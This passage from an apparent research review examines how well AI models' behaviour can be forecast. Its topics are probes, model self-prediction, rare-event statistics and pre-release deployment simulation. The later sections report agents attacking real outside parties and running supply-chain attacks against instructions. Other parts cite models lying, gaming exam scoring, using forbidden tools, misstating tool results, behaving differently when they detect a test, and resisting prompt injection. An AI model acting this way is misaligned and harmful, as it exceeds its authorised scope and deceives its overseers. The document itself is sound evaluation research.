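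They also found that steering works better when the outcome is still open. In one response about the profit on a book, they could often steer the model towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, until it wrote the word "loss" at token 114. After that, steering almost never worked. Across the positions they tested, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the original probability of the target answer. They analysed only four questions, but the result suggests that successful steering may be a sign that the decision is still unsettled.

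Kortukov and colleagues, whose probes we described at the beginning, also used resampled rates as their target. They had many more prompts, but each rate had considerable sampling error.

### Accuracy beside the ceiling

Most probe studies compare their results with random guessing or with always predicting the most common outcome. These comparisons don't show how much of the remaining error a better probe could remove. Suppose a model makes the same decision 99% of the time on each of 800 prompts, and 75% of the time on each of another 200. A probe that always predicts the model's usual decision on the first group but guesses at random on the second will be right about 89% of the time.

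| Prompts | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 800 nearly certain | 99% | 99% |
| 200 open | 50% | 75% |
| All 1,000 | 89% | 94% |

The probe gives no information about the decisions that were hard to forecast, even though its overall figure is close to the ceiling. It may only have learned to distinguish requests that fit a tool from those that don't, which a person could often do by reading the prompt.

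A study could settle the matter by running each test prompt ten or more times, estimating the ceiling on accuracy from how often pairs of runs agree, and reporting that ceiling beside the probe's accuracy. It should report both figures separately for nearly certain and open prompts, using some of the runs to sort the prompts and the rest to score the forecasts. It should also report how well a forecaster does from the text alone. For probes applied before the first token, this takes as few as ten ordinary runs per prompt, far less computation than resampling at every token.

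If a probe reached 75% accuracy on the open prompts in the example, no other probe could do better at that point in the run, and a more accurate forecast would have to wait until the model had written more. If the probe stayed at 50%, it would be missing information available in the activations or the prompt.

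## How well can a model predict its own choices?

When a model is asked what it would do, it answers before sampling the tokens that settle the decision, so its prediction can at best give the right probability for each option. Chance is unlikely to explain errors in those probabilities, or a wrong prediction of a one- or two-word answer produced by greedy decoding.

### Training models to predict their own answers

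In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of the replies they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be given "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its reply. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions were whether its reply would be an even number, or whether it would pick the option that brought in more money. Asking for a property of the reply stops the model from ignoring the question and continuing the prompt. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

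Before fine-tuning, models' predictions of their own behaviour were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six kinds of task that weren't in this training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. It was still wrong about half the time, even though the lowest achievable error rate was close to zero because the correct answers came from greedy runs and were mostly very short.

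"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" also tested whether a model has information about itself that others lack, by training models to predict each other's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's answers, reached 31.8%. The gap wasn't just a difference in ability, because Llama predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

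In a separate test, Binder and colleagues sampled replies and predictions 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, perfect predictions would give "a" as the second character 70% of the time. When the task was to continue lists of animals, training Llama to predict its own answers cut the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training a different model to predict Llama's answers cut it only to 21.3.

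Under the Brier formula, an average gap of 23 points adds at least 0.053 to the lowest possible score, and an average gap of 8.7 points adds at least 0.008. Training may therefore have brought the self-report's score quite close to the lowest possible on this task. This is surprising because the training examples were all greedy answers, which contain no information about how likely the alternatives were. Llama's gains on other properties were smaller.

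Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, first working out its reply internally and then reading off the property. This would explain why training failed on longer outputs. Models couldn't beat the most common guess when asked for the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. A model can compute one word in a single pass through the network, but it can't compute a whole story that way. (Long greedy texts also vary with server load, so the floor was probably higher for some of these questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.)

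Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", a behavior that matters far more to most forecasters than the second character of a reply. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### Reported rates and measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict rates instead of single answers. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, knowledge, yielding to pushback, gaming an exam's scoring rules, lying under pressure, forbidden or harmful actions by agents, and how often an agent hands a customer over to a human. They tested six small or medium-sized models, plus three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

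Each evaluation has many conditions. In the pushback test, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and its rate is how often the model drops a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. Blandfort and Pawar measured the rate for each condition, obtained a forecast of it, and calculated the correlation between the two across conditions. A high correlation means that the forecasts rise and fall with the measured rates, but the forecasts could all still be too low.

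| Source of the forecast | Average correlation | Median share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model on itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Model on itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | 0.23 |
| Model on itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 | 0.27 |
| Model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact items | +0.28 | 0.36 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact items | +0.35 | 0.47 |
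| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 | 0.69 |

The models gave much the same wrong answers each time, so inconsistency can't explain the weak self-reports. When Blandfort and Pawar split each model's repeated answers into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95.

### How much of the shortfall is chance?

Blandfort and Pawar used a simulation to estimate the noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. They treated the measured rates as true and generated two new sets of measurements from them, each with the same number of samples as in the experiment. They correlated the two sets, repeated this 300 times and averaged the results. Because both sets contain sampling error, their correlation is the square of what a perfect forecast would achieve against one of them, so its square root is the ceiling. They dropped every combination of model and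 evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71.

A perfect forecaster should therefore have scored at least 0.71 on everything that remained. The best self-predictions of a rate typically reached 27% of that perfect forecaster's score, which means they captured about 7% of the predictable variation (0.27 squared). The other models' average behaviour captured 48%.

The ceilings are only estimates, but another check doesn't depend on them. Sampling error in the measured rates limits the accuracy of every forecast scored against them. On the exam-gaming test, the other models' average behaviour correlated with the target's at +0.89, while the target's own forecasts reached only +0.29. On the knowledge test, the figures were +0.83 and +0.43. The measured rates were evidently precise enough for a much better forecast to score well, so random variation accounts for little of the shortfall on these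 tests.

The evidence is weaker for agents. In four of the nine evaluations, the model saw only the opening state of a run before forecasting. In one, an airline's customer-service agent deals with a simulated customer who keeps demanding something that company policy forbids, and a run can last 40 steps. To forecast how often it would give in, the model would have to average over all the ways the conversation might go. That evaluation also had only seven test conditions, and even the other models' average behaviour had no predictive value there (−0.09). Poor forecasts here may reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction more than a lack of self-knowledge. But in the five evaluations where the exact items contained everything relevant, self-predictions still averaged only about +0.31, compared with +0.69 for the other models' average behaviour.

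The most damaging errors came when models denied a behaviour outright. PropensityBench puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. Given a description of this situation, every model predicted that it would use the tool essentially 0% of the time in every condition. Among the models whose behaviour varied enough to score, the actual rate averaged about 42%. Forecasting single runs from these denials would have given a Brier score of about 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

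### The same answer about any assistant

In Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted their own rates slightly less well when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general, given the same test items. The difference could easily be chance, but the lack of any clear benefit from asking about themselves is the paper's most telling evidence that models know themselves poorly. Each model's forecasts about itself also fitted other models almost as well (+0.25) as they fitted the model itself (+0.27).

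Showing models their own record gave them no advantage over an outside analyst either. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the analyst, predicted the remaining rates better from the same record (+0.28) than the models themselves did (+0.19).

Asking models about "you" rather than a generic agent did change the level of their answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rate an average of 15 points lower than a generic agent's. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is flattering, they put their own rate higher. In one comparison, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, against 49% when the same question was asked about a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar observe that "would you" tends to draw out a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the generic question draws out an estimate of frequency, which is what a forecaster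 needs.

This failure is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge on tests where the models behave differently from one another. On the knowledge test, the models mostly did badly on the same subjects, so only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. A model could therefore predict its own results well there without any self-knowledge. On the airline test, the figure was about 97%, but that estimate is unreliable because the test had few conditions. Larger models didn't clearly predict themselves better. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, the frontier models' unaided self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17.

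### Predicting a word or a conclusion

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, returned to forecasts about single prompts, without fine-tuning. In one task, a model has to predict the word at a given position in its own answer. Ten models were right 38% to 60% of the time. The target was again the start of a greedy answer, so randomness accounts for almost none of the error. The positions tested go up to the tenth word according to the main text but only the third according to an appendix, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

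Naphade and colleagues tested whether a model can predict where its reasoning will lead, using 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. A model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, ending each run with a probability for each option. In separate runs, it either predicted those final probabilities without reasoning or gave its immediate probabilities. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its final probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, than its immediate probabilities were.

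This is evidence that the model can anticipate some of the effect of its reasoning, but it concerns stated probabilities rather than choices. A model might put option A at 70% and then choose A every time. The prompt could also have improved the score by making the model more cautious, because KL divergence heavily penalises forecasts that are too extreme.

Across their tasks, Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), and interpreted this as privileged access. But the other models had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, and the dilemmas were ones on which three judge models had disagreed. If a model uses its own opinion as a guess for both itself and other models, it will predict itself better because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model.

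### Do models have privileged self-knowledge?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this problem of resemblance, which is central to the dispute. The study gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It compared how much more probable a model made one sentence than the other with which one the model picked when asked which was better English. The two methods agreed only weakly. More importantly, a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one with the same design trained from a different random start. The same pattern held for next-word prediction.

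Llama and GPT-4o differ much more than such twins do, so the advantage that Binder and colleagues found might come from that difference and not from introspection. But the two results don't contradict each other, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues had found little ability to do so before training.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers or each other's. Both improved a great deal, but each predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. These are small models, though, and Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage of less than one point in GPT-3.5, their weakest model.

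Some evidence that models can predict their own choices is hard to explain by their general knowledge of AI assistants. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment with models fine-tuned to weigh the attributes of options by randomly chosen amounts. The models were asked in a fresh conversation how heavily they weighed each attribute, and their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights driving their choices. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights, so common sense about preferences wasn't enough. The fine-tuned models may still have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing how they decide, though this matters little to a forecaster if the report is accurate.

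Another test is whether a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), outside models predicted a model's behaviour better after reading its own explanation than after reading one by a different model, even a stronger one, that had seen only its inputs and outputs. The advantage may come partly from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, also had an advantage.

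*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an intermediate interpretation in which models predict themselves better than others can because they use the same learned concepts to predict and to choose, without needing any awareness of their own processing.

Blandfort and Pawar ran the experiment that best reconciles the findings. They repeated Binder and colleagues' training on newer models, then tested those models on both kinds of forecast.

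| Model | Accuracy on a property of one reply | Correlation of self-reported with measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting a feature of their next reply, but none became much better at reporting how they behave across situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, though they haven't tested it, that this is because the start of a reply depends on activations the network computes when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect those activations to the answer. On this account, how often a model does something across many situations isn't present in any single computation, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact.

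Teaching a model such facts also changes how it behaves. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on its own measured rates, its behaviour shifted enough that its new self-reports partly described how it had behaved before the training.

It is reasonable to think that a model has some privileged knowledge of how it would reply to a prompt it can see, at least for short replies and after training. For the tendencies people usually ask about, such as whether a model would yield, lie or break a rule, the evidence favours the view that the model predicts its behaviour from a general theory of AI assistants, with a bias towards flattering answers.

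### Why ask for a probability?

A model that predicts its choice by simulating one run of itself does no better than the second copy described earlier, which is right less often than a forecaster who always names the more likely option. But naming the more likely option doesn't show how likely it is. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time would give the same answer, "I would refuse", as one that refuses 99% of the time. If that answer is scored as a 100% forecast, its expected Brier score in the first case is 0.40, worse than the 0.24 for a forecast of 60%.

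It is less clear whether models can supply such numbers. Most studies have models estimate the probability that an answer or a piece of work will be correct, which also depends on facts outside the model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models tended to overestimate it by less, but there was no such trend in the Llama and GPT families.

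More information doesn't necessarily improve an agent's forecasts. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents judging a finished solution were less well calibrated than agents judging the task before starting. Since extra information can't worsen the best possible forecast, the agents must have used it badly.

The form of the question matters. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) compared asking for a single confidence score with asking for probabilities spread over all the possible answers. The second method gave better-calibrated results for every model tested. It also suits decisions, since a model can divide 100% among complying, refusing and asking a question. But a model that is well calibrated about facts may not be well calibrated about its own behaviour, and one that flatly denies it would break a rule may put 100% on following it.

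In a single experiment, forecasts of an agent's success can contain both unavoidable error and error that a better forecaster could avoid. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured the confidence that two untrained agents stated at each step of simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, this confidence separated tasks the agents tended to complete from those they tended to fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But at the first step, it couldn't separate successful from failed runs of the same task, with an AUROC of 0.53 for one agent and 0.40 for the other. Because the runs had barely begun to differ, even a perfect forecaster could have done little better than 0.5.

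Over whole runs, when the differences had become visible, the AUROC of the stated confidence for runs of the same task rose only to about 0.65 for both agents. Counting the steps taken so far, without using the stated confidence, would have given 0.75 and 0.68.

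## Why are rates and dispositions easier to forecast, and how well is it done?

The random draws that limit any forecast of one decision largely cancel out over many. If a model makes a decision with probability $p$, the share of $n$ independent runs in which it does so typically misses $p$ by the standard error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For a rate of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.46 with 10,000. But someone who predicts that the decision won't occur in the next run will still be wrong 30% of the time, however many runs they have seen.

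Coding agents show the contrast well. In the 60,000-run study described earlier, many tasks ended differently from one run to the next, yet the total scores hardly moved. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.1 over 500 tasks, the total score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{500}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points},$$

or about seven tasks. The study measured spreads of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Scores are this steady only when an agent repeats the same tasks. If an agent that solves 34% of tasks got 500 new ones of the same kind, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, because the new set might be a little easier or harder.

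### Rare behaviour and clean records

Rates of rare behaviour take far more runs to measure. The relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of cases observed, so measuring a rate to within 10% takes about 100 cases. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 replies, observing 100 cases takes about a million replies.

Often a test finds no cases of the behavior it looks for. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. A clean record of 300 runs therefore rules out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish a model that never misbehaves from one that does so once in 1,000 runs.

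The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in any of the four Claude models it tested in spring 2026. Even 1,000 runs per model without sabotage would not have ruled out a rate of 0.3%. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

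The same reasoning applies to a perfect record of success. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed UK AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that weren't cut short, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The $3/n$ rule gives a slightly high estimate for so few runs. By the exact calculation, the highest plausible failure rate for 12 runs is 22%. Success rates this close to 0 or 100% allow someone to forecast a single run with some confidence. But these rates hold only for that version of the test, in which a set-up error gave the models more access than the institute intended.

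Some rates take far more runs to estimate than others, so UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise enough.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

We can measure the rates of a model already in use by counting. Forecasting them for a model that nobody has used yet is harder, and the previous section showed that models' own reports of their rates are a poor guide. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead replay real conversations to forecast these rates. They work at OpenAI and have access to ChatGPT traffic from users who allow the company to use their data.

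They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is its forecast rate. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to measure the observed rate.

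The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2 was the model it succeeded.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
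| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Supports extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation predicted that false claims about tools would triple and that needless requests for confirmation would fall by about half. Across all the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation must arise because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others and stay so from one model to the next.

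A tougher test of the simulation is whether it beats simply reusing the previous model's rates. Judged against the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation and GPT-5.2's rates both had a median error of a factor of about 1.5 over the 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would do better on average log loss, but it didn't (p = 0.66). It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours overall, and on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A simulation is worth running when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

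One large error accounted for much of the result of that comparison. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator misuse per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 21 times higher. Chance can't explain the gap, because in the sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations the real rate would produce about 70 cases and the predicted rate about three.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulation. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between those results and the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. For the behaviours with the largest errors, the environment caused most of the error. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the live service, a problem they have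 since fixed.

The other source of error is that people's conversations change. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may account for part of that. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might have improved their forecasts.

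OpenAI also tests models on a fixed set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests correctly predicted the direction of the change for 7, and the simulation did so for 12. The gap was smaller across all 27 changes, where the tests were right for 16 and the simulation for 20.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, so the replacements weren't quite forecasts in the ordinary sense, but hindsight couldn't have shaped them because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. Later corrections were made after the outcomes were known, which makes the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts in estimating rates (p = 0.047) only suggestive.

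### Outsiders and agents

Few people outside a company can sample its customers' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Picking the better-behaved of two models from the forecasts was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts this accurate are useful for telling common problems from rare ones, but not for ranking two similar models.

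Agents are harder to replay because someone has to simulate their tools. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tool replies for coding agents used inside OpenAI. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources.

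Realism matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The figure for replayed conversations was much closer to the figure for real ones. A precise rate from a conventional test may therefore describe only how the model behaves when it is being tested.

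### Behaviour too rare to show up

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur ten times on average in a service that handles 100 million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurs. A query that the model refuses once might still get a compliant reply if it were sent a million times. They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they estimate how the highest value grows as people send more queries.

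Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the upper tails of many different distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls in a straight line:

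$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0 .$$

Setting the share $S$ to $1/n$, solving for $\psi$ and converting back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) \;=\; C\, n^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a} .$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of $Q$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast applies that factor again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

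| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

No single reply in the test was likely to show the behaviour, but the forecast is that a million queries would probably include one that produces it about one time in fifteen. The actual method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test instead of two points.

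Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote the queries, and they made forecasts for up to 90,000 of them from samples of 100 to 1,000, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

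A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

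The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the forecasts leaned towards caution. They were too low only 34% of the time, whereas even an exact value of $Q(n)$ would fall below the highest probability among $n$ queries about 63% of the time. The 63% is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries exceeds a threshold that one in $n$ exceeds. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

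Probabilities of one in a million are too small to measure by sampling replies to every query, so for most of the experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful text, or of a key word within it, from the model's token probabilities. This takes a single pass through the network. But a specific text is less likely than the behaviour it stands for. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that nobody adapts them to what has worked, although real attackers do.

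### Rates that separate models

In July 2026, some agents in one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. The test covered seven models in 122 runs, according to UK AISI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, and says researchers traced them all to a few connected behaviours. Dividing 19 by 122 would give a meaningless rate, because one decision early in a run may have led to several of the actions.

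An incident shows that a behaviour is possible but gives little idea of how common it is. To measure how common it is, the institute built 100 varied simulated scenarios, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Each scenario gives the model a security challenge and records whether it attacks parties unconnected to the challenge. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a related evaluation of OpenAI's models, found such behaviour more often in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

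The number of runs determines how reliably these rates distinguish the models. If each model had 48 runs, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra, three by Sol and none by GPT-5.5. The gap between Astra and Sol would then be about three times its standard error, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But no attacks in 48 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 6%, so the test couldn't distinguish GPT-5.5 from Sol.

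None of this shows what a model will do in one run. The best forecast from the rate alone is that the model won't attack, which is wrong 29.2% of the time for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Someone who knew the scenario might forecast better, but measuring how much better would require repeated runs of each scenario.

OpenAI's own test ranks the two models the other way round. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results can be right, because OpenAI replayed its staff's everyday work, while UK AISI set difficult security challenges and switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. A forecaster therefore needs to know what people will use the models for to predict which will misbehave more often.

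Neither rate carries over directly to other settings. UK AISI suspects that some of Astra's behaviour came from noticing that the environment was simulated, in which case the rate against real targets could be lower. *Toward a public science of model behavior* notes that researchers running tests of this kind usually pick a behaviour to measure as a proxy for a wider tendency. The 29.2% measures one action in one set of scenarios, and the OpenAI simulation gives a reason to hesitate before treating it as Astra's general disposition to exceed its authority.

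### Changing the words

In the July incident, the agents' prompt listed the networks they could attack but didn't say how they could use the open internet. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thinks this gap may have contributed to the incident. For the later simulations, UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets, though the clearer wording seems to have made this rarer.

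Milder tendencies also depend on wording. UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* (April 2026) found that the way users phrase their input affects a model's sycophancy, or how readily it tells them what they want to hear. As we have already seen, rewording a dilemma can also change which of the competing values a model chooses.

More runs of a single prompt don't help with this. Suppose a behaviour has an average rate of 30% over all the ways people might word a request, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a tester tries $w$ wordings with $m$ runs each, the variance of the estimated average is

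$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_x)}{w} \;+\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_x(1-p_x)\right]}{wm},$$

where $p_x$ is the rate for wording $x$. The tester could spend 1,000 runs in several ways.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |

In the top row, the standard error calculated from the runs alone would be about 1.4 points, but the tester's estimate would typically be 15 points from the average they wanted. The best way to estimate an average rate with 1,000 runs is to run each of 1,000 wordings once, which is in effect what deployment simulation does. Measuring how much the rate varies between wordings requires several runs of each.

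### Copies that go wrong together

The same formula applies to models in use. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents under one newly written system prompt, which is the case in the top row of the table. The agents' random draws largely cancel out, but the effect of the shared prompt doesn't, because it pushes every agent in the same direction. A forecaster who expects 300 agents to show a given behaviour could easily find that 150 or 450 do.

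A forecaster who has the prompt beforehand can test it and predict the share to within one or two percentage points. Forecasting is harder when the shared influence appears only later, such as a web page with hidden instructions that all the agents read on the same day.

Agents that influence one another can be unpredictable as a group even when nothing outside them changes. For example, agents might share a log that starts with ten entries, three of which record an agent breaking a rule. Each new agent picks an entry at random, repeats the recorded action, and adds its own action to the log. Before any agent acts, each has a 30% chance of breaking the rule. But the first few choices shift the odds for every later agent, and the share of rule-breaking settles at a different level in each group.

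This is Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. In the example, the final share has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points however many agents join. For 10,000 independent agents, it would be less than half a point. Testing agents one at a time could measure the 30% very precisely but would not reveal this spread. To measure the spread, a tester would have to run whole groups and count each group as a single observation.

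### When is a rate enough?

A rate is enough when the harm from each case is limited and the cases add up. At the observed rate of 35.2 cases of calculator misuse per 100,000 replies, the company should expect about 3,520 cases, give or take 59, in 10 million independent replies. It can't tell which users will be affected, but it can judge whether the total is acceptable, whether the new model is better than the old one, and how many complaints to prepare for. The main danger is an error in the rate rather than chance variation, since the simulation's forecast for this behaviour would have led the company to expect 170 cases.

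An average can understate the risk when an attacker can keep trying until the model fails. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 19% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 98% at the older rate. For attacks in which the attacker adapts over a conversation, OpenAI scores the model on whether it withstands every one of $n$ attempts.

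Sometimes a single decision matters most, as when an agent could delete a company's only copy of its records. The deletion rate is still the best available forecast of that decision, and the owner can weigh it against the harm a deletion would do. But it is hard to show that the rate is low enough. If the owner would accept a risk of no more than one in a million, the $3/n$ rule requires three million independent runs without a deletion, all in situations like the real one.

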